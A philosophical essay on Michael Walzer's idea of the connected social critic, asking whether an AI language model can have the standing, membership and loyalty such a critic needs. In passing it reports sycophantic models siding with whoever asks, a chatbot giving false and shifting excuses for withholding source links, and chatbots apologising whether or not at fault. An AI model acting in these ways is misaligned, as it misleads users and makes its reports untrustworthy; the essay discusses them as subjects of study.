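# Standing, membership and loyalty: can an AI system be a connected critic in Walzer's sense?

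## What Walzer means by a connected critic

Social criticism is public argument about what is wrong with a society, such as its laws, its customs or the way its rich treat its poor. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer thinks the best critic is usually a "connected critic", a member of the community who holds it to values it already professes and wants it to do well. He disagrees with the long-standing view that a critic must step outside the society and judge it impartially. Walzer had human beings in mind, but people now also get criticism of their countries, employers and churches from AI systems. Whether such a system could be a connected critic depends on what the connection consists of.

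Walzer was born in New York in 1935, taught at Princeton and Harvard, and moved in 1980 to the Institute for Advanced Study. For decades he wrote for and edited *Dissent*, a magazine of the anti-Stalinist left. Reiner (2011), in *Political Thought and Political Action*, traces his method to that politics, arguing that a left that wants equality in practice has to start from what actual citizens care about. Walzer is a fair example of his own theory. He told Martel (2025), in *How to dissent*, that he is "in some ways a patriotic American" and also a critic of much of what America does in the world.

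### Where a critic's standards come from

Walzer developed the idea in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, which began as three lectures in November 1985. Two were the Tanner Lectures at Harvard, and he gave the third, on the Hebrew prophets, at Harvard Hillel the next day. Before turning to criticism, he asks how people arrive at moral standards and describes three "paths".

On the path of discovery, both the religious leader who climbs the mountain and the secular philosopher look for moral truths that hold whether or not anybody believes them. The secular philosopher does this by setting aside his own interests and looking at the world, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, from "no particular point of view". Walzer complains that the secular version discovers so little. Nagel defends the principle that we should not be indifferent to other people's suffering, and Walzer responds, "I knew that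 already."

Philosophers who take the path of invention design a fair procedure and accept whatever rules come out of it. John Rawls did this when he asked which principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Walzer responds with a story that he admits is a caricature. Travellers from different cultures meet in outer space and have to cooperate, so they lose all memory of their own values and talk in a pidgin. They would probably agree on rules that served them well enough there, but Walzer asks why they should have to live by those rules once they get home. He compares this to designing a decent hotel room, which doesn't show that every home should look like one.

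The remaining path is interpretation, which Walzer prefers. People already live inside a morality, which he compares to a house that one family has occupied for generations, with unplanned additions. Moral argument is then like the work of a judge facing conflicting precedents. Two people who start by asking what the right thing to do is soon ask what the right thing is "for us to do".

### The imperial judge and the local judge

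Walzer opens the second lecture by defining social criticism. He points out that "social" identifies both the critic and what is criticised, much as "self" does in "self-criticism", whereas "literary" in "literary criticism" identifies only what is criticised. Critics are mostly "members, speaking in public to other members", and through their talk a society reflects on how it lives. Walzer concedes that he is stipulating this definition, and claims only that it should come first in the dictionary's list of meanings. Because no definition can show that outsiders criticise badly, he needs arguments for that claim.

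He aims them at what he calls the conventional view, on which the critic must be detached both emotionally and intellectually. The critic must be dispassionate, having broken with the warmth of belonging, and objective, having dropped the parochial and self-flattering beliefs of his society. The view has a distinguished history. *Justice After Identity* (2026) follows the search for an impartial standpoint from the Stoics through Hume to Rawls, and also records the political theorist Iris Marion Young's objection that dominant groups can pass off their own standpoint as the universal one. The view also appeals to common sense, since someone who says "our country" seems likely to go on to say "right or wrong", as in the naval officer Stephen Decatur's famous toast. Walzer answers the toast by citing Carl Schurz, who told the US Senate in 1872 that a country in the right should be kept right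 and a country in the wrong put right. Our country is still ours when it behaves badly, and that may be a special reason to criticise it.

Walzer has two better replies than Schurz. The first is historical: very few actual critics, from the prophets onward, were detached. Many were marginal, which people confuse with being detached, but a marginal person is still tied to the society in an awkward and often painful way, and the pain is a large part of why he criticises. Without that tie, he may have no reason to go on. Walzer's second reply is to ask why a perfectly disinterested spectator would bother to object to anything. He quotes the novelist Arthur Koestler, who believed that European civilisation was doomed and found, when he looked at the matter with detachment, that it did not even disturb him. Koestler also wanted to fight evil, but that was a separate attitude. This is an argument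 about psychology, and a dispassionate person with a strong sense of duty would be a counterexample, but defenders of detachment still have to explain why the detached observer cares.

Walzer contrasts two figures. The first is an imperial judge in a backward colony, who stands in a privileged place, has access to "advanced" or universal principles, and applies them rigorously. He may well be benevolent, but his only interest in the colony is to bring it to the bar of justice. The second is a local judge, Walzer's model for the connected critic, who "earns his authority, or fails to do so" in argument with the people he lives among. He protests, sometimes at real personal risk, and appeals to principles that the locals hold. If he has picked up ideas abroad, he tries to connect them to the local culture. Walzer's examples include Gandhi in India, Orwell in Britain, and Alexander Herzen, who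 spent much of his life in exile from the Russia he criticised.

Birth does not determine which kind of judge a person is. In the tighter version of the analogy, the imperial judge is a native who went to school in Paris or Oxford, broke with everything he grew up with, and came home out of duty to correct the place. Walzer also allows that an outsider can become a social critic if he "manages to get himself inside" by entering imaginatively into local practices, though he says little about how much imagination that takes.

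A local judge who can appeal only to what his society already believes seems unable to get beyond those beliefs. Walzer borrows his answer from Marx and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Rulers have to justify themselves to the people they rule, so they claim to serve everybody, and then they can't live up to the claim. By equality, the middle-class French revolutionaries meant something fairly narrow, chiefly equality before the law and careers open to talent. But the word also had larger meanings, which made it more useful to them, and later radicals used those meanings against capitalism.

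In the chapter *Maximalism and The Social Critic* of *Thick and Thin*, first published in 1994, Walzer (2019) imagines an Egyptian scribe whose pharaoh has promised to see justice done. The scribe can list the injustices that the pharaoh tolerates, which is brave but leaves the ideal unchanged. He can also argue that royal charity never ends poverty, and that keeping the promise would require dividing up the land. That demand is radical, but every step of the argument starts from something the pharaoh has said.

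### Amos in Israel, Jonah in Nineveh

Walzer's third lecture gives the idea a concrete example in the prophet Amos, who lived in Israel in the eighth century BC, when a new upper class had grown up around the court and the cities. Amos accuses the rich of lying down beside the altars "upon clothes taken in pledge". Under the law in Exodus, a lender who takes a poor man's garment as security must return it by sundown, because the man has nothing else to sleep in. Amos's listeners knew this law, and the line means nothing to a reader who does not. Walzer adds that nobody would call it a universal rule, since other societies have other ideas about pawned goods that are not obviously unjust.

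Amos also makes an argument, which is a good example of criticism from inside. The merchants he attacks keep the Sabbath, but they are impatient for it to end so that they can get back to selling grain with false balances. So people can observe the holy day scrupulously and still trample on the poor. But one stated purpose of the Sabbath was to let servants rest as well as their masters, and anyone who remembers that has to admit that the laws against oppression take priority over the ceremonies. The priest Amaziah, who wants Amos gone, offers no rival account of what Israel's religion requires, and Walzer takes his silence as a kind of admission.

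For Walzer, a connected critic does more than report a consensus. Israel's religion in Amos's day was contentious and plural, and it became coherent later, partly through the prophets' work. Amos chose among the available materials and told his listeners a plausible story about which of their values were fundamental. Walzer therefore rejects the objection that Amos had an easier task than modern critics because ancient Israel, unlike modern societies, shared one creed.

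Walzer contrasts the connected critic with the biblical Jonah, whom God sends to Nineveh, a foreign city whose gods, laws and history he neither knows nor asks about. Jonah's whole prophecy is one sentence: "Yet forty days and Nineveh shall be overthrown." Walzer calls him a detached critic and "a mere messenger". Jonah had too little in common with the Ninevites to hold a long conversation with them.

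Jonah and the people of Nineveh did have something in common, however, since they understand him and turn away from "violence". Walzer explains this by a minimal code of prohibitions against murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty, which turn up in almost every human society. He thinks no philosopher discovered these prohibitions and no one designed them; they emerged slowly from many people's experience of living and fighting with one another. Amos applies the same code to Israel's neighbours. He condemns Damascus for extreme cruelty in war, Gaza for carrying off a whole population, Tyre for breaking a treaty, and Ammon for slaughtering pregnant women. In each case the victims are foreigners or enemies, and Amos says nothing about how Damascus treats its own poor.

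The code therefore gives an outsider real grounds for criticism, but only limited ones. Walzer puts the boundary roughly between rules against violence, which come out of dealings between peoples as well as within them, and rules against oppression, which come out of a shared life. He grants that the two overlap. His hardest case is the Spanish in Central America, who condemned human sacrifice as contrary to nature. He says they may have been right and their argument probably matched the victims' feelings, but in practice it served mainly as an excuse for conquest. In *Thick and Thin* he gives a happier example, Amnesty International, which he thinks does useful work so long as its members resist the urge to impose a complete morality on everyone.

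### Distance in inches

Walzer accepts that a critic this close to the people he criticises still needs critical distance to see what is wrong, but he disputes what the distance is from: "It's not connection but authority and domination from which we must distance ourselves." He argues that people who run things, or who hope to advise someone who does, find it hard to look steadily at the parts of a society that most need scrutiny. He quotes a Talmudic sage's advice to would-be sages, which includes never seeking the intimacy of public officials.

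Walzer illustrates the connected critic with the old and the young. The old criticise because they remember when things were better, and the young because they have recently learned the society's ideals and taken them seriously. Both groups hold familiar beliefs but are not in charge. They stand apart from the getting and spending, like kibitzers at a card game, but still want the game to go well. Walzer writes, "A little to the side, not outside: critical distance is measured in inches." A *Review Essay* in the journal Logos highlights Reiner's phrase for this stance, "marginalized attachment". Locke's case shows how small the distance can be. He wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* in exile in Holland, but any English Protestant would have recognised his central argument that faith must be sincere to save anyone, so forcing people to profess it is useless.

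### Four conditions

Walzer never lists requirements for connection, but a reader can draw four from what he says. Not all of the names for them are his.

Walzer says that enemies lack "standing", and his example is Jean-Paul Sartre during the Algerian war, but he does not define the term. Here it means the entitlement to address a criticism to someone and expect an answer, which a person can lack while saying something true.

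The idea of membership is also Walzer's, and he says it distinguishes Amos from Jonah. Membership has two parts. Amos knows the values of the people he criticises, and they recognise him as one of them. A critic cannot give himself that recognition, however much he has studied.

The phrase "shared fate" comes from readers and does not appear in the lectures. Walzer writes that the local judge not only wishes the natives well but "seeks the success of their common enterprise", and that the prophets kept their eyes on "the fate of the covenanted community as a whole". These lines describe what the critic wants and attends to, which is different from having something to lose if the community fails. Amos plainly did have something to lose, since he would have shared in Israel's ruin, but Walzer's argument relies very little on this.

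"Loyalty" is also a summary term. In the lectures, Walzer mentions "loyalties" in passing as one of the things the detached philosopher shakes off. He describes the connected critic in terms of commitment, solidarity and concern, and loyalty is a reasonable name for a commitment that survives disagreement. But the term needs a qualification, which Brian Barry supplied in his 1989 London Review of Books review of *The Company of Critics*, Walzer's later book on twentieth-century critics. Barry distinguishes two senses of identifying with a group. In one, a person feels that he belongs, cares what happens to the group and wants to take part in its life. In the other, he puts its interests ahead of other people's and refuses to judge it by universal standards. Barry accuses Walzer of exploiting the confusion between the two, and insists that caring about a society does not mean wanting its good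 at the cost of injustice to others. That seems right, and a usable notion of loyalty should include only the first sense.

A critic can have some of the four without the others. The colonial native who returns from Oxford to correct his homeland is a member by birth, but he does not think of its enterprise as his. Herzen remained committed to Russia in exile, though he lived beyond the reach of much that happened there.

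### Better criticism, or criticism that people hear

Walzer praises connection for two reasons, which he tends not to distinguish. First, it makes criticism better. He says that knowledge of a single nation and its history makes Amos "so rich, so radical, so concrete". In a strange country Amos might see the oppression, but he could not name it in words that meant anything to the people there. Second, connection makes people more likely to listen to criticism. Prophecy would have had little effect without the memories it called up, and people discount what their enemies tell them.

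"Better" here means something like more specific, and better aimed at how this society in particular goes wrong. It cannot mean "more often correct", since Walzer says that no standpoint guarantees correctness. He also thinks connected criticism is less likely to slide into compulsion, which is a separate merit. A criticism can have all of these qualities and still be ignored, as Walzer's own pair of prophets illustrates. The Ninevites repented after one sentence from Jonah, a stranger, while Amos, with his command of the tradition, apparently had to leave the shrine at Beth-El where he had been preaching. Walzer mentions in a parenthesis that none of Israel's own prophets could report a success like Jonah's, but he treats this as one of the tale's ironies and moves on. A tale proves nothing about how audiences behave, but this contrast is an odd thing to set aside if being heard is half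 the case for connection.

Elsewhere he seems willing to drop that half. In *Social Criticism and Social Theory*, Walzer remarks that "arguments with no prospect of success can still be morally necessary". And two of the writers he respects in *The Company of Critics* failed to persuade their audiences. According to Barry, the philosopher Martin Buber stayed on in Israel after its foundation, giving advice that people ignored, and the exiled writer Breyten Breytenbach went on addressing Afrikaners who rejected him completely.

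Barry accepts little of either claim. He grants only that a critic who wants to convince people has to appeal to something they already believe, and he calls this a weak condition, since any modern society contains a great variety of ideas to appeal to. He also thinks that outsiders can address their criticism to other outsiders, and that in a bad enough case they should intervene. His example is American slavery. He argues that the South's own norms would have led at most to somewhat kinder treatment of slaves, and that abolition came from Northerners who took "all men are created equal" as a universal truth. The example does less damage to Walzer's view than Barry supposes, because that sentence is from the Declaration of Independence, which Southerners also claimed as theirs. An abolitionist who quoted it against them was doing very much what Amos did. Barry does establish that a criticism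 can be right, and worth making, whoever makes it. Walzer is left with a narrower claim about the detail and aim of criticism, which his examples support well. The claim about who gets heard is factual, and it needs experimental evidence more than examples of prophets.

### What a language model is

A company builds a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by training a program on an enormous store of human writing to predict text, then training it further to behave as an assistant with a chosen character. Several parties therefore shape anything it says about a society. The people who wrote the training text provide its moral vocabulary, most of them unknowingly. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) describes models at this first stage as "microcosms of the social totality", which carry a society's moral ideas together with its injustices, and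 which represent small communities poorly if they have left little in writing. The paper says the developer's further training "chisels away" moral systems that the model already contains and leaves the particular values of whoever did the training. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats models as "descriptive mirrors of their data and design" and denies that they are moral agents. A business that builds the model into a product, such as a bank's help desk or a tutoring app, then writes standing instructions about its role, its tone and the subjects it should avoid, which customers usually never see. The user chooses the question, describes the situation from one side, and can push back on an answer until the model gives way. Models are known to agree with or flatter the person they are talking to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

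## What a critic without standing loses

Jean-Paul Sartre opposed France's war in Algeria, the way France fought it, and the colonialism that he thought made both inevitable. Walzer calls him a brave and consistent critic of French society but thinks he spoiled his own criticism. Sartre committed himself to the FLN, the movement fighting for Algerian independence, and then seemed unable to criticize it. He also described himself as an enemy of France and even a "traitor", as his right-wing opponents did. An enemy, Walzer writes, "lacks standing", and people "accept and simultaneously discount" what their enemies say against them.

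If a French reader accepted that the war was unjust, it isn't obvious what was left for him to discount. He might have discounted Sartre's word as evidence, since a man who condemns only one side may go on condemning it whatever it does. Or he might have discounted Sartre's claim to a reply, thinking the criticism entirely sound but feeling that France owed no account of itself to somebody who had gone over to the other side. Walzer doesn't separate the two. His remark that discounting is especially easy when enemies apply "universal" principles only to us fits either.

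Sartre could have presented himself as one more member of the domestic opposition, since everyone in France knew the idea of self-determination and the FLN's leaders had learned it there. The Afrikaner writer André Brink did roughly that. When the South African establishment regarded dissidents like him as traitors, he replied that such dissidents were defending the best of the Afrikaner heritage. Walzer counts Brink as a connected critic, so opponents can't remove a critic's standing just by denying that he has any. On this account, Sartre lost his standing by agreeing with his opponents that he had none.

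### "Look who's talking"

Philosophers discuss the same puzzle in private life as the problem of "standing to blame". A person accused of doing wrong can deny the act, or admit it and offer a justification or an excuse. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people often do neither, and instead attack the accuser's right to accuse. One such retort is "Look who's talking", as when Shapiro reproaches Goldstein for missing an evening at the club and Goldstein answers that Shapiro missed two last week. Cohen called another "You're involved in it yourself". For example, a Nazi officer can't condemn a subordinate for obeying the officer's own order, although everyone else can. People also say "Mind your own business", which accuses the critic of meddling.

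Critics are usually said to lack standing because of hypocrisy, complicity or meddling, but none of these rebuts the charge. Goldstein missed the evening whether or not the critic has standing to complain. Most of the literature concerns indignant blame, in which one person angrily reproaches another for a particular act. Social criticism is often calmer and usually targets a law or a custom, so these arguments apply to it mainly where the critic accuses somebody and wants a response.

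The accuser's record has no bearing on whether the accused did wrong, so its relevance to standing needs explaining. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, argues that a person has standing only if he is committed to the values that condemn the act, and that past behaviour is evidence of commitment or the lack of it. Todd imagines two commanders of a Nazi death camp, each of whom orders a guard to check the fence and sound the alarm if prisoners are escaping. The guard does so, and the prisoners die. Steffen is an ordinary Nazi and has no standing to blame the guard. Jonas is secretly working against the regime, had to give the order to keep his cover, and picked the guard he thought likeliest to show mercy. Jonas has standing to blame the guard, though Jonas is just as involved as Steffen. Todd concludes that complicity removes standing only when it shows that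 the accuser doesn't care about the value at stake.

Todd distinguishes meddling, where the critic lacks standing in relation to the person he criticises, from hypocrisy, where he lacks it in relation to morality. Someone who sees a friend constantly interrupting his partner may have to keep quiet because it isn't his place to speak, but he is entitled to feel indignant. Someone who treats his own partner the same way isn't entitled even to feel indignant.

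In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller describe a hypocrite as someone who is disposed to blame others, but not herself, for breaking a rule, without good reason for the difference. They argue that the right to blame rests on the moral equality of persons. A hypocrite implicitly rejects that equality and so forfeits the right, much as a son who disowns his family can't later claim his inheritance. They accept that the argument also applies to people who make exceptions for somebody else, such as a mother who scolds one son but not the other for the same offence. Walzer's complaint about Sartre and the FLN is similar.

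Snedegar, in *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame*, thinks that accounts of this kind leave too many people with standing. Suppose a colleague lied yesterday to get out of a tedious task. He did it from weakness, feels guilty and means to do better. Today he catches you telling the same lie and is indignant. The colleague cares about honesty and makes no exception for himself, yet Snedegar thinks you could still ask who he is to blame you. On Snedegar's account, indignant blame demands that the wrongdoer express remorse to the blamer. Complying puts the blamer in a position rather like that of a victim who receives an apology and gets to decide whether to let the matter rest. The colleague hasn't earned that position because he is no better than you about lying.

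People's intuitions about the guilty colleague are shaky, and Snedegar concedes that the two sides may have reached a stalemate over such cases. But the account of what the blamer loses doesn't depend on those intuitions, and it explains well how someone can accept a criticism while discounting the critic. The wrongdoer still has good reason to feel remorse and to apologise to the victim, and refuses only to express that remorse to this accuser.

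### Whether there is anything to lose

Macalester Bell doubts that hypocrites lose any standing. Nobody thinks that blamers lose the right to blame by being mean, petty or arrogant, so it is unclear why hypocrisy should take it away. She also argues that "we can learn from the morally corrupt", and that if blaming required a clean record, hardly anyone could blame anybody. Fritz and Miller reply that their condition concerns a person's present dispositions, so ordinary sinners can meet it, and that Bell has confused the value of blaming with the right to do it. Their reply is fair about rights, but it does not answer Bell's point that a hypocrite's criticism can still teach its target something, which is the point that matters most to a social critic.

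Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, argues that talk about standing is an indirect way of talking about the wrong itself. Blame is appropriate when it is accurate and the response it demands is in proportion to the wrong. Both are often hard to judge directly, and it can be easier to see who is doing the blaming. Suppose a man on his porch announces which of his married neighbours is at fault for not putting out the rubbish. If they reply "None of your business", they are partly telling him that he doesn't know how they divide the chores. Or suppose a man who habitually berates waiters is outraged when a friend does it once. Calling him a hypocrite points out that his outrage is disproportionate. Yaure argues that once we stipulate that the blame is accurate and proportionate, it is hard to say what is still wrong with it. For example, a careless driver in the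 passenger seat may surely object when the person at the wheel takes a corner too fast.

Yaure and Snedegar disagree less than they seem to. Yaure counts it as disproportionate to demand amends for a wrong done to somebody else, so Yaure treats as disproportion part of what Snedegar calls lost standing. They do differ over the remedy. A critic whose word listeners discount as evidence can recover by showing the grounds for the criticism, but the grounds won't help if listeners reject the critic's claim to a reply. Todd makes this point about the question "Who are you to blame me?", which nobody can answer with proof of guilt.

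### Reasons and demands

A wrongdoer who already means to apologise to the victim can tell a critic that he feels terrible and is on his way to apologise now, or that he will apologise, but not because this critic, of all people, told him to. Snedegar points out that the wrongdoer's reasons for apologising are the same in both cases and don't depend on the critic, yet only the second reply dismisses the critic.

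Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, retell the American philosopher Stephen Darwall's best-known example, in which somebody is standing on your foot. You could tell him that the world would be better with fewer crushed feet, or appeal to any affection he has for you. A bystander could say much the same on your behalf. But you can also demand that he move, and you owe him no further explanation, because you have the authority to make that demand. The authority is mutual. In making the demand, you treat him as a free and rational being who can understand it, act on it and make demands on you in turn. He may think your demand unwarranted and refuse, but he still has to take it seriously, and he ordinarily owes you his reasons.

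Pointing out a reason and making a demand are therefore separate acts, even when a critic does both in one sentence. Almost anyone may point out a reason, though Yaure suggests an exception for a critic who had no right to learn the facts because they belong to a politician's private life. A demand is different, because ignoring a justified demand from someone with standing wrongs that person. People easily mistake one act for the other. Snedegar thinks this happens to vegetarians and climate activists, who may only be pointing something out when their listeners react as though to a demand for contrition.

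Walzer, borrowing from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, thinks other people's demands affect us so strongly because we want to be able to justify our actions to others. Nobody can do this alone, so morality takes shape as a conversation with "our relatives, friends, and neighbors". On this view, a neighbour's objection stings in large part because the neighbour is one of the people to whom we wanted to justify ourselves.

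### Can a model be a hypocrite, an accomplice or a meddler?

For Fritz and Miller, blame consists of a belief that somebody did wrong together with an attitude such as resentment or indignation. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has either. If it has neither, it doesn't blame anyone, so it can't strictly be a hypocritical blamer. Its behaviour can still look very much like hypocrisy to users. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz describe an exchange from November 2024 in which a user asked a chatbot for links to its sources. The chatbot answered that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user pressed the point, it withdrew the claims about copyright and said instead that its training data contained no web addresses and its instructions ruled out links. "Look who's talking" would be a natural reply if the same chatbot went on to criticise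 the user for inventing an excuse to get out of a dull task.

Whether the retort would succeed depends on the account of standing. Fritz and Miller's hypocrite won't blame herself, but chatbots produce self-blame at the slightest prompting. Magnus and colleagues observe that chatbots tend to apologise when a user complains, whether or not the complaint has any basis. Snedegar would compare records, and this chatbot's record on excuses is no better than the user's. Todd would ask about commitment to honesty, which for a model means asking how it behaves across a great many conversations.

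A model has never committed most human failings, such as abandoning a spouse or neglecting an elderly parent. Todd is inclined to think that people also lack standing if they would have done the same thing in the wrongdoer's place. Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, disagrees and holds that only ordinary hypocrisy, about things the blamer has actually done, compromises standing. If Isserow is right, a model's standing to criticise most failings is not compromised, but only because it never had the opportunity to commit them. On Snedegar's account, a blamer has to have earned the position from which to demand remorse. A parent who stayed when tempted to leave has done something to earn it, but never having had the opportunity to leave does little to earn it for a model.

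Partiality is a more serious charge. A sycophantic model that condemns an absent boss and makes excuses for the employee using it behaves like the mother with two sons. Fritz and Miller distinguish her from a person whose blame merely varies with mood and who therefore keeps the right to blame. Similarly, a model whose verdict changes with the wording of the question may only be erratic, but one that reliably favours whoever is asking shows the kind of inconsistency that makes a human critic lose standing. Yaure's version of the complaint holds whether or not the model has any attitudes, because the user can learn very little from the severity of such a verdict about how bad the boss's conduct was.

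A model can be an accomplice in a fairly plain sense. Cohen counts helping with a wrong and supplying the means for it as ways of being involved in it, and a model that drafts a misleading advertisement on request has done both. Suppose it condemns the same advertisement in another conversation. By Todd's test, its standing to do so depends on what the earlier help reveals about its commitments. Jonas had a reason for giving his order that was consistent with hating its result. A model that simply did as the user asked can point to no such reason, so its help is some evidence against any firm commitment to honest advertising.

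The developer's complicity is often easier to establish. Van der Rijt and colleagues mention the exploitation of workers and data, and the environmental cost, among the problems earlier research has found with chatbots. If a chatbot criticises a clothing firm's labour practices, a manager at the firm might tell the company that built the chatbot to look at its own. That is a fair reply when the company is using the chatbot to speak for itself. It is much weaker against a customer who asked the question for her own purposes and repeats the answer, because she is a third party, and Cohen leaves third parties entirely free to criticise.

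Models mostly criticise because somebody asked, and the invitation seems to settle the question of meddling between the two parties to the conversation. A man who asks what was wrong with his behaviour at dinner can't complain that the answer is intrusive. But people often ask for something other than criticism. Van der Rijt and colleagues found that when a user kept asking Microsoft's Copilot for an offensive joke, it could reply with a remark about considering the impact that jokes can have. A human comedian might fairly say the same before agreeing to write one, because a writer has a stake in what she writes. A comment on the user's sense of humour in general would be harder to defend.

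An invitation also has limits even when the user really wants criticism. The person who asks can waive only their own objection. If a woman asks whether her brother treated their mother badly, the brother hasn't invited criticism, and one citizen's question doesn't invite criticism on behalf of a country. An invitation also doesn't give the critic knowledge. If one of the spouses called Yaure's man on the porch over to take her side, he would know no more about the chores, and he would have heard only half the story. Models are very often in his position. An invitation therefore answers "Mind your own business" when the complaint is that the critic is being rude, but not when the worry is that the critic may be inaccurate.

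### Respect that nobody returns

All this treats a model as a human critic with a doubtful record. Van der Rijt and colleagues think the problem is more basic. They start from Darwall's point that authority between persons is mutual. If I recognise someone's authority to make demands on me and they can't recognise mine, I have simply submitted to them. They use the example of Incitatus, the horse that, according to legend, the emperor Caligula wanted to make consul. Senators who solemnly heeded the horse's opinions would degrade themselves, because a horse can't respect them in return. They argue that a chatbot can't either, and that it is more misleading than the horse because it fluently produces the language of respect. They conclude that a user who treats a chatbot as a moral agent fails to respect himself.

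They apply this to advice, which is close to criticism. A person who gives advice bears some responsibility for it and may earn gratitude or blame. A chatbot doesn't, and they compare asking one for advice to asking a cash machine for life tips. They also discuss a help-desk chatbot that might respond to a customer who wants a human by asking why he doesn't try the chatbot first. On one reading, the chatbot is demanding that the customer justify himself, which it has no standing to do.

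A customer who thinks a chatbot has criticised him unfairly has little recourse against it. More generally, *Beyond Personhood* (2024), a paper on the limits of treating AI systems as persons, argues that even if people could blame a language model, there may be no way to hold it responsible. Holding someone responsible implies taking a step, such as imposing a penalty, to shape their later conduct. Improving the model seems to be such a step only in a trivial sense, and it leaves open how the model should have behaved.

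The customer can usually get an apology from a chatbot, but Magnus and colleagues argue that it fails as an apology. They measure it against the philosopher Nick Smith's categorical apology, which has twelve features, including accepting responsibility, committing oneself to reform, and having the appropriate emotions. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold has two of them, or perhaps three or four. A chatbot's apology is wordier but no better. Apologising is an act of taking responsibility and beginning to repair a relationship, and they hold that chatbots lack the beliefs, intentions and moral agency to do it. Chatbots also apologise whether or not they were wrong, so users can't even treat the apologies as admissions. On Darwall's account, the ability to demand an apology and the ability to give one go together, so a chatbot's inability to apologise is further evidence against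 a model's standing to demand remorse.

Both papers assume that chatbots lack the relevant capacities. Van der Rijt and colleagues call this by far the dominant view, though Magnus and colleagues cite two philosophers, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think that models probably have something at least somewhat like beliefs. Part of the case against chatbot apologies is also becoming outdated, because it relies on chatbots forgetting a user between conversations, which by the paper's own account the better versions no longer did.

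*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) avoids the dispute about capacities by treating standing as a position that people confer on a participant by keeping score of what speakers are committed to and entitled to. A model's lack of standing would then be a fact about current practice, which people could change. This may well be right for some kinds of standing, and recognition by other people is certainly part of belonging to a community, but the account seems less convincing for demands. Even if the senators had voted Caligula's horse Incitatus into office and entered his opinions in the record, he couldn't have listened to a reply.

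### Reasons without a sender

An obvious answer to these arguments is that a reason does not depend on anyone presenting it. If a scrap of paper blew in through the window and you read on it that you had promised to repay your sister by March, you would have the same reason to pay her as before.

Magnus and colleagues give this answer some support while arguing about something else. Following the philosopher Fintan Mallory, they allow that people can treat a chatbot's statements as if they were assertions without being confused. A friend can tell you to look up from Orion's belt without either of you believing in a Greek hunter, because the fiction directs your attention to a real patch of sky. But pretending that a chatbot is sorry directs your attention only to the chatbot. As a possible exception, they mention that users could learn something from a chatbot's apologies if it apologised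 more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

Criticism can be divided the same way. "You promised her the money by March, and it's June" is about the world, and a user can check it. "I'm disappointed in you" and "You owe me an explanation" are about the speaker, and are useless if nobody is there to be disappointed or to hear the explanation. Amos's argument about the Sabbath is almost all of the checkable kind, so anyone who knows what the Sabbath was for can follow it, whoever makes it.

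Van der Rijt and colleagues would probably not accept such a simple division. They think that even asking a chatbot for the most reliable sources on the Middle East, or for a work schedule that doesn't neglect one's family, presupposes moral and rational attitudes the chatbot lacks, and so offends the user's dignity. That is too strong, because a user who notices that the proposed schedule leaves no Sundays free and corrects it hasn't deferred to anyone. But they are right that "neglect" is a judgement, and a user who accepts the schedule without checking it is relying on the chatbot to make that judgement.

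The less a critic explains the basis for a criticism, the more it matters who the critic is. If a model sets out the facts and the standard it is applying, the listener can test both. If it just calls a policy cruel, the listener has only the model's reliability to go on. Todd gives the example of a new film critic who publishes a glowing review of a terrible film. She can admit her mistake at once, but her reputation as a judge of films recovers slowly, as she builds a better record. A model can also build such a record, and people can rely on it without owing the model a reply.

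The answer fails when the reason is one that a particular person creates. Your demand that I get off your foot gives me a reason that comes from you, and only your forgiveness can release me from your grievance. A scrap of paper can't make that demand or forgive me. If Darwall's account of authority is right, neither can a system that is unable to recognise anyone else's authority.

Lacking standing is a real loss for a critic of society, though it leaves most of the argument intact. A French reader persuaded by Sartre's case against the war could have made the same case to his own government in his own name, and the government would have found it harder to brush aside. On Walzer's account, Sartre could have recovered his standing by speaking as a Frenchman in opposition, but a model has no obvious way to do the same. Snedegar thinks that brushing off blame from someone who has the standing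 to give it probably wrongs that person. A user who dismisses a model's criticism wrongs nobody by doing so, but he still owes his sister the money if the model was right about the promise.

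## Membership: whether a model is inside the community

Sartre could have spoken as a Frenchman because he was one. To regain standing in the same way, a model would need a community of its own to speak from, and whether it has one depends on what makes anybody a member. Walzer argues that Amos's criticism of Israel goes deeper than Jonah's criticism of Nineveh because Amos knows the fundamental values of the people he criticises and "is recognized as one of them". Walzer also takes for granted that Amos takes part in the life he complains about, since the critics he describes are mostly members talking to other members.

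People can have one of these without the others. A historian who has spent thirty years studying the records of a Welsh mining village may know its values better than the residents do without belonging to it. A baby born there belongs to the village but knows nothing about it. In Walzer's account, the Bolshevik leaders were Russians who had kept some feeling for their country through years abroad, but they came home with a theory that had no Russian roots and made no serious effort to connect it with what Russians valued. Their rivals, the Social Revolutionaries, attacked rural capitalism by telling a story about the *mir*, the old village commune. Walzer suspects that the story was largely fanciful, but many Russians held the values in it, so the criticism made sense to the villagers it was about.

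### What a model has read

A model's best claim to membership is its knowledge of the community's morality. On Walzer's account, Israel's law was a common possession, not the property of a priesthood. Deuteronomy says that the law is not in heaven or beyond the sea, and it tells people to talk about it at home and on the road, when they go to bed and when they get up. A system that learns from an enormous record of what people have said to one another ought to pick up this kind of morality rather well. Walzer remarks that modern readers need footnotes to follow the prophets, as the crowd at Beth-El presumably did not. A model has learned from those footnotes as well, and can explain why a lender had to return a poor man's cloak by sundown and what the Sabbath was supposed to do for servants.

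For Walzer, an outsider gets inside a community by entering imaginatively into its practices, and a model can do something like this on request. If a user asks how a strict Sabbath-keeper would judge a shop that opens on Saturday night, a good model will reason in the tradition's terms. A model that reasons this way is at least not intellectually detached.

For Walzer, Amos's power lies in his ability to say what oppression means and how people experience it "in this time and place". A model usually gets its information about the time and place from one user's description. Walzer compares Amos in a foreign country to Samson in Gaza, except that Amos would be tongueless rather than eyeless. A model is closer to Samson himself, since it has the words but can't look around. For example, it can state the biblical law on cloaks taken in pledge, but it has no way of noticing whose cloaks are lying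 beside the altar.

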